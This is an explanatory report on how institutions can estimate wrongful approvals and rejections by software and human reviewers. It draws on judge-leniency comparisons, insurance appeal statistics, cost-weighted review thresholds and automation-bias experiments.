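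Only 7% of the strict officer's loans defaulted, compared with 10% of the other officer's. But random assignment gives both officers about the same number of applicants who would repay. The strict officer lent to 159 fewer of them, and so must have refused about 159 more. Comparing the two officers therefore reveals false rejections, even though neither saw what happened to the applicants they refused.

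Comparing a lenient loan officer with a strict one doesn't reveal every false rejection. Nobody knows how many of the lenient officer's 100 refusals were wrong, so anywhere from 159 to 259 of the strict officer's 300 refusals could have been wrong. The only conditions for this calculation are that cases are assigned at random, that there are a fair number of them, and that borrowers' behaviour doesn't depend on which officer approved them.

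Lakkaraju and colleagues use a method called contraction, which tests software by using differences in leniency. In the example, the software would remove the 200 loans it rates riskiest from the lenient officer's 900. If fewer than 49 of the remaining 700 borrowers defaulted, the software would have done better than the strict officer while granting the same number of loans. The method can't test software that approves more people than the most lenient officer does. It also leaves out the 100 applicants whom that officer refused, some of whom the software might have approved.

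Researchers who want to describe the applicants on whom the officers differ commonly assume *monotonicity*, meaning that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would. Under this assumption, the 200 extra loans all went to people the strict officer would have refused, and 159 of those people, about 80%, repaid. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* examines how an averaged version of this assumption can fail when judges interpret evidence differently or apply different thresholds to different kinds of case. An officer who is generous overall but hard on the self-employed would violate monotonicity.

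Kleinberg and colleagues relied on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random. In their simulation, jailing defendants by the algorithm's ranking instead of the judges' choices cut crime by up to 24.8% with no more people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 42.0% with no more crime. These figures are estimates that depend on how well the comparison between judges predicts what jailed defendants would have done if released.

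### Randomising the advice instead of the decision

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk tool without releasing people by lottery. After an arrest there, a judge can release the person without payment or demand cash bail. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, scores the risk that the person will miss court or reoffend, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The judge made every decision, and chance determined only whether the judge saw the recommendation.

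Decisions made with and without the tool can then be compared like those of the two loan officers. If the judge, when using the tool, released fewer people who then stayed out of trouble, the tool must have led to that many more needless demands for bail. This comparison measures the difference between the two error rates, but not either rate alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference, although the judge agreed with the tool's recommendations about 6 percentage points more often when they were visible.

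The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate bounds on how well it would have done. The doubtful cases are those in which the judge demanded bail and the tool would not have. All of these defendants might have reoffended if released, or none of them. According to D'Amour, when the tool is compared with a single decision-maker and both types of error count equally, the width of the resulting range is twice the share of doubtful cases. If 5% of cases are doubtful, the range for the difference in error rates is 10 percentage points wide. Data from both halves of a trial can narrow it further.

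In Dane County the tool was usually harsher than the judge when they disagreed, which kept the doubtful group small. Even at the end of the range most favourable to the tool, it would have demanded bail needlessly more often than the judge did. The judge alone did better than the tool alone if a needless demand for bail is treated as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new offence. When needless bail was given less weight than that, the result was ambiguous, and the tool did not do better than the judge at any weighting tested. The analysis used interim data from about 40% of the cases enrolled.

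This result is compatible with the large simulated gains that Kleinberg and colleagues found, because the two studies used different courts and assumptions. Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on a large set of court records, while the other study tested an existing score based on age and criminal history. Together they don't settle whether software generally makes better bail decisions than judges, but they show that researchers can test the question without seeing every outcome.

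### Filling in the missing outcomes

Some analysts estimate the missing outcomes instead. They usually assume that the outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that refused applicants would have turned out like approved applicants with the same recorded attributes. Liu and colleagues show that this assumption yields a single figure rather than a range. The assumption fails if an officer refused someone for a reason that isn't in the file, such as an evasive answer at interview. Even without it, Liu and colleagues can sometimes show that the current tool is worse than an alternative, whatever the missing outcomes are, and they explain how to construct the better tool.

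Bad guesses about rejected applicants distort an estimate more when more applicants are rejected. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the bias in the estimated share of people who are qualified equals the rejection rate multiplied by the average error of the guesses. The benefits office rejects 22% of applicants, so guesses that overstate the eligibility of rejected applicants by 10 points would inflate the estimate for all applicants by 2.2 points.

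Experts can also estimate the missing outcomes. Doctors who predict recovery from brain injury never learn whether some patients would have recovered, because treatment decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) has experts judge what would have happened to these patients. It evaluates these patients separately from those with known outcomes, because an expert's opinion is weaker evidence than an observed outcome.

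### How many refusals people contest

Appeals provide evidence about the cases that outcomes don't cover. American health insurance shows how much evidence they provide. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the public programme for older and disabled people. They often require *prior authorisation*, which means the insurer must agree to pay before treatment takes place. Marketplace plans are those that people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act.

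The table draws on two analyses by the health policy organisation KFF, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026).

| | Refusals | Share appealed | Appeals won, at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2024 | 4.1 million (7.7% of requests) | 11.5% | 80.7% |
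| Traditional Medicare, prior authorisation, 2022 | 72,000 (27.6% of requests) | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Marketplace plans, in-network claims after treatment, 2024 | 85 million (19% of claims) | under 1% | about 34% |

In 2025, 14 insurers denied 12% of standard prior authorisation requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 18% in marketplace plans (MedCity News, 2026). According to Healthcare Dive, two-thirds of the Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded, as did about half of those in Medicaid and 43% in marketplace plans. The 12% isn't directly comparable with the 7.7% for 2024, which covers all Medicare Advantage insurers. Insurers only have to publish percentages, so nobody can work out how many people the 2025 refusals affected.

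The 80.7% covers only denials that were appealed, so it doesn't show that most Medicare Advantage denials are wrong, although people most often read it that way. Successful appeals reversed about 380,000 denials, or 9% of the total. Nobody appealed 88.5% of denials, so those never got a second opinion. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 98%, if none were. This range is even wider than the one for the benefits office.

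A successful appeal doesn't always prove a mistake either. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. The insurer would then have been right to refuse based on the file it had, even though the patient was entitled to the treatment. The insurer itself decides the first appeal, so a failed appeal doesn't prove that the refusal was right. Marketplace customers took only 4% of their failed appeals to an outside reviewer.

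Insurers are hard to compare by their overturn rates. Centene reversed 95.5% of the Medicare Advantage denials that patients or their doctors appealed, and Kaiser reversed 51.0%. But Kaiser's figure covers only the 1.6% of its denials that were appealed. Centene's high figure could mean that it issues denials carelessly, or that it readily corrects its mistakes on appeal.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

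In the benefits office example, 400 of the 2,200 rejections are wrong. Suppose one in ten of the 400 wrongly rejected applicants appeals, along with 10 of the 1,800 ineligible ones, and the appeal body always decides correctly. It hears 50 appeals and upholds 40, so the overturn rate is 80%, although only 18% of all rejections are wrong. The other 360 eligible people still go without benefits. If the appeal body recognised only 80% of the deserving cases, it would correct 32 wrong rejections instead of 40.

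The same 50 appeals could come from offices with very different error rates:

| False rejections among 2,200 | Share of them appealed | Corrected | Never corrected | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 40 | 0 | 80% |
| 400 | 10% | 40 | 360 | 80% |
| 1,600 | 2.5% | 40 | 1,560 | 80% |

If *q* is the share of rejections that are wrong, *w* the chance that a wrongly rejected person appeals and *r* the chance that a correctly rejected person does, then with perfect appeal decisions

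overturn rate = *wq* / (*wq* + *r*(1 − *q*)).

This equals *q* only if *w* and *r* are the same, meaning that people with good cases and people with hopeless ones are equally likely to appeal. There is little reason to expect this, because applicants who know the stated ground is false have more to gain from an appeal, and advisers tend to pick cases they can win. The bias can also run the other way, if people with the best cases are too ill or too poorly informed to appeal.

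The appeals barely help the office measure its software's accuracy. They show that at least 40 rejections were wrong and at least 10 were right, which narrows the possible range from 76–98% to 76.1–97.6%. The random check of 110 files narrowed it to about 92–96%. Appeals are still useful because they restore benefits to 40 people and reveal particular faults, such as a rule that treats every bank deposit as income.

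### What an appeal needs

A refused person can contest a decision only if they know about the refusal and their right to contest it. In a 2023 KFF survey of insured adults, 40% believed they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51% were unsure and 9% thought they couldn't. Among marketplace customers, 34% knew of this right, compared with 58% of people on Medicare. One in ten of those who had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal.

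Someone who is refused also needs a reason specific enough to answer. If the reason is "income above the limit", they can send a payslip, but without an explanation they have to prove all five requirements again. Since January 2026 insurers have had to give specific reasons for denying prior authorisation, according to California Insider. The reasons that marketplace insurers report to the government for refusing claims are much vaguer. Of these, 36% fall under "other" and 25% are administrative, which includes duplicate claims and missing information.

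A correct decision can come too late. KFF points out that even patients who win an appeal may have waited for care they needed. The delay is hardest on people leaving hospital, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that insurers refuse care after a hospital stay at substantially higher rates than other requests. A patient who needs a rehabilitation bed this week may pay for it, go home without it or accept something cheaper, and may then see little point in appealing.

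Applicants have a financial reason to contest a mistake only when they expect to recover more than the appeal costs. Suppose an appeal costs $60 in lost wages, travel and copies of records, and has an 80% chance of success. The expected recovery on a wrongful refusal of $50 is $40, so a sensible applicant gives up. On a refusal of $500 it is $400, so an appeal is worthwhile for anyone who can spare the $60. An institution that relies on appeals will therefore hear least about small refusals and refusals of people with no money to spare, even if its software gets those cases wrong most often.

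## How do unequal error costs decide which cases people should review?

Outcomes and appeals reveal some mistakes after the decision, but a reviewer who checks a recommendation beforehand can prevent the harm. Few offices have the staff to check everything, so they have to choose. A check is worthwhile if it saves more on average than it costs. For a single case, let *e* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *d* the catch rate, *L* the loss from the error and *c* the cost of the check. The check saves *L* only if the recommendation is wrong and the reviewer corrects it, which happens with probability *e* × *d*. The office should therefore review the case when

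*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors, an error costs $500, and a check costs $10 (15 minutes of staff time at $40 an hour). If a recommendation has a 10% chance of being wrong, checking it saves $40 on average, so the check is worth doing. If the chance is 2%, the check saves an average of $8, which is less than it costs. The break-even chance is *c*/(*dL*) = $10/(0.8 × $500) = 2.5%.

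Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Let *q* be the chance that the software has read a field correctly, and *r* the chance that the field is wrong after a person has reviewed it. Accepting the field without review costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average, and reviewing it costs *c* + *rL*. Review is therefore better when

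*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*.

If a wrong decision loses $500, a review costs $10, and 2% of decisions are still wrong after review, then a reviewed case costs $20 on average. An unreviewed case costs more than that when the software has over a 4% chance of being wrong, so review saves money on average when the software is less than 96% likely to be right.

The two conditions are the same if reviewers never overturn a correct recommendation, because the only errors left are the ones they missed, and *r* = *e*(1 − *d*). Lonkar's version also covers errors that reviewers introduce. If the software is right 99% of the time and 2% of fields are wrong after review, review raises the error rate from 1% to 2% and does harm even when it is free. Review can never appear harmful under the simpler rule, so an office should use that rule only where reviewers rarely overturn correct recommendations.

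### What a false approval must cost

In the invented benefits office, approvals and rejections differ in both *e* and *c*. The table is based on the review times given earlier, including the average of 9 minutes to find the one requirement that a wrongly approved application fails, and on the assumption that reviewers catch every error.

| | Rejections | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 2,200 | 7,800 |
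| Wrong recommendations | 400 | 200 |
| Chance of error | 18.2% | 2.6% |
| Minutes spent on correct ones | 1,800 × 3 = 5,400 | 7,600 × 15 = 114,000 |
| Minutes spent on wrong ones | 400 × 15 = 6,000 | 200 × 9 = 1,800 |
| Total | 11,400 (190 hours) | 115,800 (1,930 hours) |
| Minutes per error found | 28.5 | 579 |
| Cost per error found, at $40 an hour | $19 | $386 |

Reviewing all the rejections pays for itself if a false rejection costs more than $19, and reviewing all the approvals pays for itself if a false approval costs more than $386. The two reviews give the same return per hour when a false approval costs about 20 times as much as a false rejection (579/28.5).

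Suppose instead that reviewers catch half of the false approvals and 80% of the false rejections. Each corrected false approval then takes 579/0.5 = 1,158 minutes and each corrected false rejection takes 28.5/0.8 = 35.6 minutes, so the break-even ratio rises to about 32. (Missing an error also changes how long the check takes. A reviewer who misses a false rejection stops after 3 minutes, and one who misses a false approval goes through all five requirements. Allowing for this raises the ratio to about 36.)

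An office needs the dollar figures to decide whether a review is worth doing, and the ratio to decide which review to do first. If both errors cost $600, the office should check every file if it has the staff, and otherwise start with the rejections. Cofone and Strandburg judge the ratio for food stamps to be below one, which also puts rejections first, by a wide margin.

The ratio of 20 depends heavily on who applies. If half of the 10,000 applicants were ineligible, the same software would make 250 false rejections and 500 false approvals. Finding a false rejection would take 69 minutes and finding a false approval about 152, so the break-even ratio would be only 2.2. An office that copied its review policy from another programme could easily have its staff review rejections when they should review approvals, or the reverse.

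### Approve, reject or ask a person

If the software also estimates the probability *p* that each applicant is eligible, treating all approvals alike wastes that information. Let *A* be the loss from a false approval and *B* the loss from a false rejection. Approving the applicant loses (1 − *p*)*A* on average, and rejecting them loses *pB*. An office without reviewers should therefore approve when *p* is above *A*/(*A* + *B*), a formula that *Imbalanced classification* (2020) also gives for cost-based decisions. If *A* is $500 and *B* is $1,000, the threshold is one third.

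Every threshold implies an error cost ratio, even if nobody chose that ratio. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) points out that the usual default of 0.5 means both errors are equally costly. Forecasting an arrest whenever its probability exceeds 0.33 implies that a missed arrest is twice as costly as a false alarm. A threshold of 0.75 implies that a false alarm is three times as costly as a missed arrest.

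Human review adds a third option, which costs *c*. If reviewers are always right, the software should approve alone only when (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *c*, and reject alone only when *pB* is less than *c*. This gives two thresholds:

- approve when *p* is above 1 − *c*/*A*;
- reject when *p* is below *c*/*B*;
- send everyone in between to a person.

With a $10 check, the office approves cases above 98%, rejects those below 1% and reviews the rest. The review range shrinks as checks become more expensive. It disappears when a check costs more than $333, because following the software's best guess then never loses more than the check would cost. The range also shrinks when reviewers catch fewer errors, so less effective reviewers should receive fewer cases. For example, if they catch only half of the false approvals, the upper threshold falls from 98% to 96%.

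The idea goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow, who worked out when a pattern recognition system should decline to answer in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Researchers call this a *reject option*, where "reject" means that the machine declines to decide, not that it turns down the applicant. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes Chow's rule as two thresholds. If either error costs 1 and declining costs *c*, the machine answers yes when its estimated probability of yes is above 1 − *c*, answers no when it is below *c*, and declines in between. With *c* = 0.2, the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.2.

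Chow's rule deals with ambiguous cases, where the available facts don't settle the answer. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish these from novel cases, which differ too much from the model's training data. A model can give a wrong answer with high confidence when an applicant has a kind of income that was absent from that data, so an office needs a separate test of how much each application differs from it.

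Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, show that unequal error costs can lead to very different review thresholds. Their software predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for migrating salmon. They assign illustrative costs of 100 units to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert review. A "safe" prediction therefore needs review once its chance of error exceeds 1%, while a warning needs review only above 33.3%, so no single confidence threshold works for both.

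### Reviewers who know more but change nothing

A reviewer who knows something the software doesn't can improve a decision only if that knowledge could change it. If an office approves anyone with an estimate above 33%, the software's estimate for an applicant is 90%, and nothing the reviewer could find would lower it below 70%, the office will approve either way. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that the value of consulting a person equals the average loss from keeping the software's choice after hearing the person's answer, so the value is zero when no possible answer would change the choice.

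Shah and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays, using an AI model and five radiologists' readings for five conditions, which gave 25 pairs of reader and condition. When a false alarm and a missed finding were equally costly, the readings that most improved the model's predictions also tended to be worth most to the decision (the average correlation was 0.48). The researchers then made a false alarm five times as costly as a missed finding, which raised the threshold for acting from 1/2 to 5/6. Few of the model's estimates were near 5/6, and only 7 of the 25 pairs still contained any case in which the reading was worth something. Among the cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, 97.4% of the readings had no estimated value, even though the readings contained the same information as before.

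An office may waste reviewers' time by sending them the files on which people and software most often disagree. It should first ask which files could end in a different decision.

### Spending a fixed number of hours

The two-threshold rule can send people more cases than they have time to review. An office with fixed staff hours should rank cases by the loss averted per minute of checking (*e* × *d* × *L* divided by the minutes the check takes) and work down the list until time runs out.

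Suppose the benefits office has 500 hours for review, its reviewers catch every error in the cases they review, and both kinds of error cost the same. The reviewers spend 190 hours on the rejections and find 400 errors. In the other 310 hours, they review approvals in random order and find about 32 more. If they had spent all 500 hours on approvals, they would have found 52 errors instead of about 432.

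Using a score to rank approvals by risk can help reviewers find many more false ones in the same time. If the riskiest tenth of the approvals contains half of the 200 false ones, checking that tenth takes 185 hours, or 111 minutes per error found. The break-even ratio against rejections falls from 20 to about 4 for these files. Reviewers who start with them would find about 107 false approvals in the 310 spare hours, instead of 32.

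*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* shows that the best cases to review are those with *p* closest to 50% if every check takes equally long, both errors cost the same, reviewers are perfect and the probabilities are accurate. When the losses differ, a check saves the most at *p* = *A*/(*A* + *B*). With the losses of $500 and $1,000, that is 33%, where a perfect check saves $333 before its own cost. Checks save less as *p* moves away from 33% in either direction, because the expected loss without review is smaller.

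Ranking cases only by their chance of error ignores whether a reviewer can fix the error. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two review queues using 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and only 144 could be reviewed. One queue ranked answers by risk of error. The other multiplied that risk by the seriousness of the error and by how easily the available evidence could correct it. Both queues included about 40% of the wrong answers, close to the maximum possible with 144 reviews. But the evidence could correct about 102 of the errors in the second queue, compared with about 43 in the first.

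Despite this gain, the second queue left more serious errors unreviewed. It also left out every answer that overstated a claim's scope, because Park and colleagues had rated these as hard to correct. They set the ratings themselves and didn't test them on human reviewers. A benefits office that ranked files this way might never open those with missing documents, which can belong to the people who most need help. It could avoid this by reserving some review hours for randomly selected files.

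Ranking by value per minute can also leave time unused at the end of a shift. If 15 minutes remain, a 3-minute check that saves $36 ranks above a 15-minute check that saves $150, but doing the short check first leaves only 12 minutes, which is too little for the long one. Finding the best combination of checks is known as a knapsack problem, but with hundreds of short checks, the simple ranking loses very little.

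A case ranks higher for review when a specific defect has been identified, because the check takes less time and may catch more errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates this for US food aid. Reviewers take 10 minutes to search one part of a case, such as earned income, and correct an error there half the time. If an AI tool has flagged a specific discrepancy, they take 5 minutes. In the simulation, 80% of flags are real errors, and reviewers correct 80% of those, so each correction from a flag takes about 8 minutes of review on average. If one part in ten contains an error, each correction from an ordinary search takes an average of 200 minutes.

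New federal penalties begin at an error rate of 6%, and 27 jurisdictions had a simulated rate at or above that. Using risk scores alone to choose which files to review could bring 25 of them below 6%, using flags alone could do so for 19, and using both could do so for 26. Where risk scores alone were enough, they typically took about seven times as much review time as the combination. Flags alone worked in fewer jurisdictions because a tool that reads the file can't flag a job the applicant never mentioned. These results depend on assumed review times and catch rates, and Chohlas-Wood describes the tool's accuracy on real files as an open question.

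Reviewing one case also delays the others. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts this delay as part of the cost of a review, so the longer the backlog, the more likely an error must be to justify a review. Social media companies account for the cost of waiting by ranking posts in moderators' queues by predicted views, severity and review time, according to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024). A standard rule for such queues is to start with the job that has the highest cost of waiting, weighted by how quickly staff can finish it. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) shows that this rule can waste capacity when a post's eventual audience is still unknown, since a short wait might show that the post needs no review. The cost of waiting is easier to predict for a family whose food aid has stopped.

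### Capping one error instead of pricing both

An office that can't agree on the losses can use the *Neyman-Pearson* approach from statistical testing, which caps one error rate and then makes the other as low as possible. For example, the office might decide that its software may reject at most 5% of eligible applicants, and then look for the threshold that rejects as many ineligible ones as possible within that limit.

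The cap still implies a ratio between the costs of the two errors. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, use an example with two equally common groups whose scores follow bell curves, with averages of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Capping errors in the lower group at 5% puts the threshold at 1.645 and misclassifies 36% of the higher group. An office would choose the same threshold if it thought the capped error was 3.6 times as costly as the other, because the higher group's curve is 3.6 times as high as the lower group's at that point. People may find it easier to agree on "no more than 5%" than on "3.6 times as bad", but they should still work out the cost ratio their cap implies.

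Choosing the threshold that gives exactly 5% errors in a sample of past cases also doesn't reliably keep the true error rate under a 5% cap. Tong and colleagues simulated this method 1,000 times, and the true rate exceeded 5% in about half of the runs, because a sample can understate the true rate as well as overstate it. They therefore leave a margin. With 1,000 past applicants known to be eligible, a threshold set at exactly 5% would reject 50 of them. To be 95% sure of staying under the cap, the office should allow only about 38 rejections. With fewer than 59 such applicants, no threshold based on their scores can give that assurance.

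Nie and colleagues, whose system looks for errors in mathematical proofs, use a cap of this kind to save experts' time. The software's rejections are final, and experts review everything that passes. Let *p* now be the share of all solutions that are valid. The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of valid solutions that the software rejects, and the *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of invalid ones that it rejects. Nie and colleagues cap the first and maximise the second. The experts' review load is then

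reviews per valid solution = 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) / (*p*(1 − FNR)).

The 1 is the review of the valid solution, and the fraction is the number of invalid solutions that get through for each valid one.

Suppose 100 of 2,000 solutions are valid (*p* = 5%) and the software rejects 5 of them (FNR = 5%). If it also rejects 60% of the 1,900 invalid ones, 760 get through, and experts review 855 solutions to find 95 valid ones, or 9 for each. If it rejects 90% of the invalid ones, 190 get through, and experts review 285 solutions, or 3 for each valid one. Without the filter, they would review 20 for each. The filter matters most when valid solutions are rare. In the benefits office, where 80% of applicants are eligible, the same formula gives 1.03 reviews per eligible applicant, and a better filter could hardly lower that number.

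Nobody reviews the 5 valid solutions that the software rejected. A research team may accept that loss to avoid hundreds of reviews, but in the benefits office a 5% cap allows 400 eligible people to lose their claims, the same number as in the example. The office would meet its cap even though 18% of its rejections were wrong. If false rejections do more harm than false approvals, the office can reverse the design by capping false approvals, letting the software approve claims on its own and having staff review every rejection.

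Another method, in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), limits how many cases of each type the software may leave undecided and sets the two thresholds from those limits. It suits an office that has a better idea of how many cases its staff can review than of how much each type of error costs.

### Disputed losses

The review rule needs a value for *L*, and different parties can give very different values. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) raises the question of who should set the balance between the two errors when software advises on how far a person goes into the justice system. It notes that unneeded intervention can harm the person and that failure to intervene can harm the community. If nobody else sets this balance, the engineer sets it by picking a threshold.

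SNAP's new penalties charge states for payment errors but not for wrongful denials. A state that considered only its own budget would set *L* for a wrongful denial at zero and never review denials. It would have a strong reason to check payments, because Chohlas-Wood found in a simulation that the reviews needed to avoid the penalty generally cost far less than the penalty. The simulation doesn't show whether such reviews would increase or reduce wrongful denials.

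The penalties also violate the rule's assumption that each error has its own loss and that the losses add up. A state that cuts its error rate from 7% to 6.5% still pays the same share of benefits, but one that goes from 6.1% to 5.9% pays nothing. Preventing an error is therefore worth a great deal to the state near a boundary and almost nothing elsewhere, although a wrong payment affects the household just the same.

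An office often doesn't need to settle the dispute over the error cost ratio, because the choice of what to review first depends only on whether the ratio is above or below the break-even point. In the invented office, the break-even ratio is 20, so people who estimate 0.5 and people who estimate 10 should both want the rejections reviewed first. Their disagreement would matter for the riskiest tenth of approvals, where the break-even ratio is about 4 and falls between their estimates.

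### Scores that are wrong

The thresholds work only if the software's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the applicants with a score of 90% really are eligible. Small errors in the probabilities matter most near the ends of the scale, where the thresholds often lie. Suppose the software gives 5,000 applicants a 99% chance of being eligible. If each false approval loses $500, the office expects to lose $25,000 by approving them all, which is less than the $50,000 that checking them would cost. But if only 96% are eligible, the office will lose $100,000 and should have checked every applicant.

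Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that Chow's rule is no longer the best when the probabilities contain errors, and propose a separate threshold for each class. Shah and colleagues tested how miscalibration affects estimates of a review's value, using simulated cases in which they knew the right answer. They shifted one of the estimated probabilities by an amount that would turn 50% into 27% or 73%. In the most affected set-ups, between 23% and 51% of the reviews with no value then appeared worthwhile, compared with none without the shift.

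A more elaborate model doesn't necessarily help. For the Columbia River, Yu and colleagues trained a second model to predict when the first would be wrong. It ranked errors slightly better than the first model's own confidence did (an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869). But it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%, and the average daily cost was the equivalent of 0.57 reviews instead of 0.42. The second model had only 1,195 days to learn from, too few to recognise a 1% risk reliably.

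The software also performed badly on rivers it wasn't trained on, with error rates between 34% and 83% at ten other stations. A safeguard flagged every day at those stations as unfamiliar and sent it to an expert. This policy had the lowest cost at eight stations, but only because the simulated expert was always right and had unlimited time. An office that moves its software to a new region or a new group of applicants should plan for much more review at first. It also has to check how accurate the rejected applicants' scores are, which it can't learn from the approvals.

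### Reviewers who add errors

A reviewer who overturns a correct approval creates a false rejection, with a different loss. If *f* is the chance that a reviewer overturns a correct recommendation and *M* is the loss from the new error, the rule becomes

*e* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *e*) × *f* × *M* > *c*.

When most recommendations are correct, the cost of wrongly rejecting eligible people during review can outweigh the benefit of catching false approvals. A reviewer who misreads 2% of the requirements that applicants meet would wrongly reject about 730 eligible people while looking for 200 false approvals. Even if staff time were free, this review would be worthwhile only if a false approval cost more than 3.65 times as much as a false rejection.

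If both errors cost the same, the test is whether review reduces the number of errors. Yu and colleagues show that it does so only if the reviewer is more accurate than the software on the cases they receive. Their software was right about 93% of the time on the days sent to review, about the same as on all days. A simulated reviewer who was 90% accurate lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and one who was 95% accurate raised it to 93.6%.

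By the same test, a reviewer in the benefits office has to be more than 82% accurate to reduce errors among the rejections, and more than 97.4% accurate to reduce them among the approvals. A reviewer who was 95% accurate on both would cut the errors among the rejections from 400 to 110 but raise those among the approvals from 200 to 390.

Yu and colleagues assumed that reviewers are equally likely to err on every case, but real reviewers make more mistakes on hard files and can see what the software recommends. An office therefore has to measure its own reviewers. Lonkar proposes recording how often they change correct output and how often they accept wrong output. Counting overturned recommendations isn't enough, because the count goes up whether or not the reviewer was right.

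## How well do people catch wrong approvals and wrong rejections?

Reviewers miss many wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Experiments don't show that either error is generally harder to catch. Which is harder to catch varies by task, partly because some errors are rarer than others and partly because disagreeing with the software can take extra work.

A low catch rate doesn't prove that the software misled anyone, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of those the pathologist gave the same wrong answer. But in 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so only 12 were switches from a right answer to a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions*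 (2026), another pathology experiment, found such switches in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make the switches more frequent, but it seemed to worsen their effect on performance.

To learn whether showing reviewers the recommendation does harm, an office has to have staff decide some of the same cases without seeing it.

### Following bad advice and trusting silence

Research on automation bias distinguishes two errors. A person makes an error of *commission* by acting on a machine's wrong advice, and an error of *omission* by failing to act because the machine gave no warning.

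*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task, with or without a computer that monitored the instruments. People with the computer missed more of the events it failed to announce, and they followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had studied both errors in professional pilots a year earlier. Pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

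If a benefits tool looks for defects, a reviewer who upholds its false rejection makes an error of commission, while one who grants a false approval because the tool flagged nothing makes an error of omission. The distinction is less clear when the tool explicitly recommends approval, because the reviewer is then following advice in both cases.

Early software for reading mammograms marked suspicious areas, and readers could be misled when it left a cancer unmarked. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2004 experiment by Alberdi and others on cancers the software had failed to mark. Readers without the software recognised 46% of these cancers, while a separate group who used it recognised 21%.

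People can be misled when software withholds a prediction, even if it explains the omission. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians which of three treatments to give patients with acute respiratory failure. On the questions the AI got wrong, clinicians working alone chose correctly 62% of the time. Those who saw the wrong prediction chose correctly 50% of the time, with more overtreatment and more undertreatment.

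Another group of clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. Their accuracy partly recovered, but they withheld needed treatments more often than clinicians working without AI. Before starting, each of them had confirmed that the message didn't indicate whether the AI had predicted that the patient had the condition. An office that shows recommendations only when the software's confidence is high should check whether its staff read a missing recommendation as a "no".

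### The Los Angeles court and 66 law students

Worledge and colleagues' audit of default judgments included a random sample of 92 requests (the paper once gives the number as 96). Six had major defects that should have prevented judgment. The Los Angeles court rejected none of the 92 on the requirements that the audit covered, so it caught none of the six. The sample is too small to estimate precisely what share of such defective requests the court catches, but if the share were above about 40%, the court would very probably have caught at least one.

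Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then had them review cases from the audit, with up to 10 minutes for each. They randomly chose which students could use the AI assistant. For each legal requirement, the assistant found relevant passages, confirmed that its quotations appeared in the file, and recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" with citations. It ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model.

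The analysis compared 204 evaluations with the assistant and 204 without. The assistant raised average accuracy on a requirement by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time by 12.8 seconds, or about a quarter. It helped most where students had to search many pages for a fact. With it, they made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed at the time the original lender wrote off the debt, 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and 47% fewer about the last payment and the legal time limit that runs from it.

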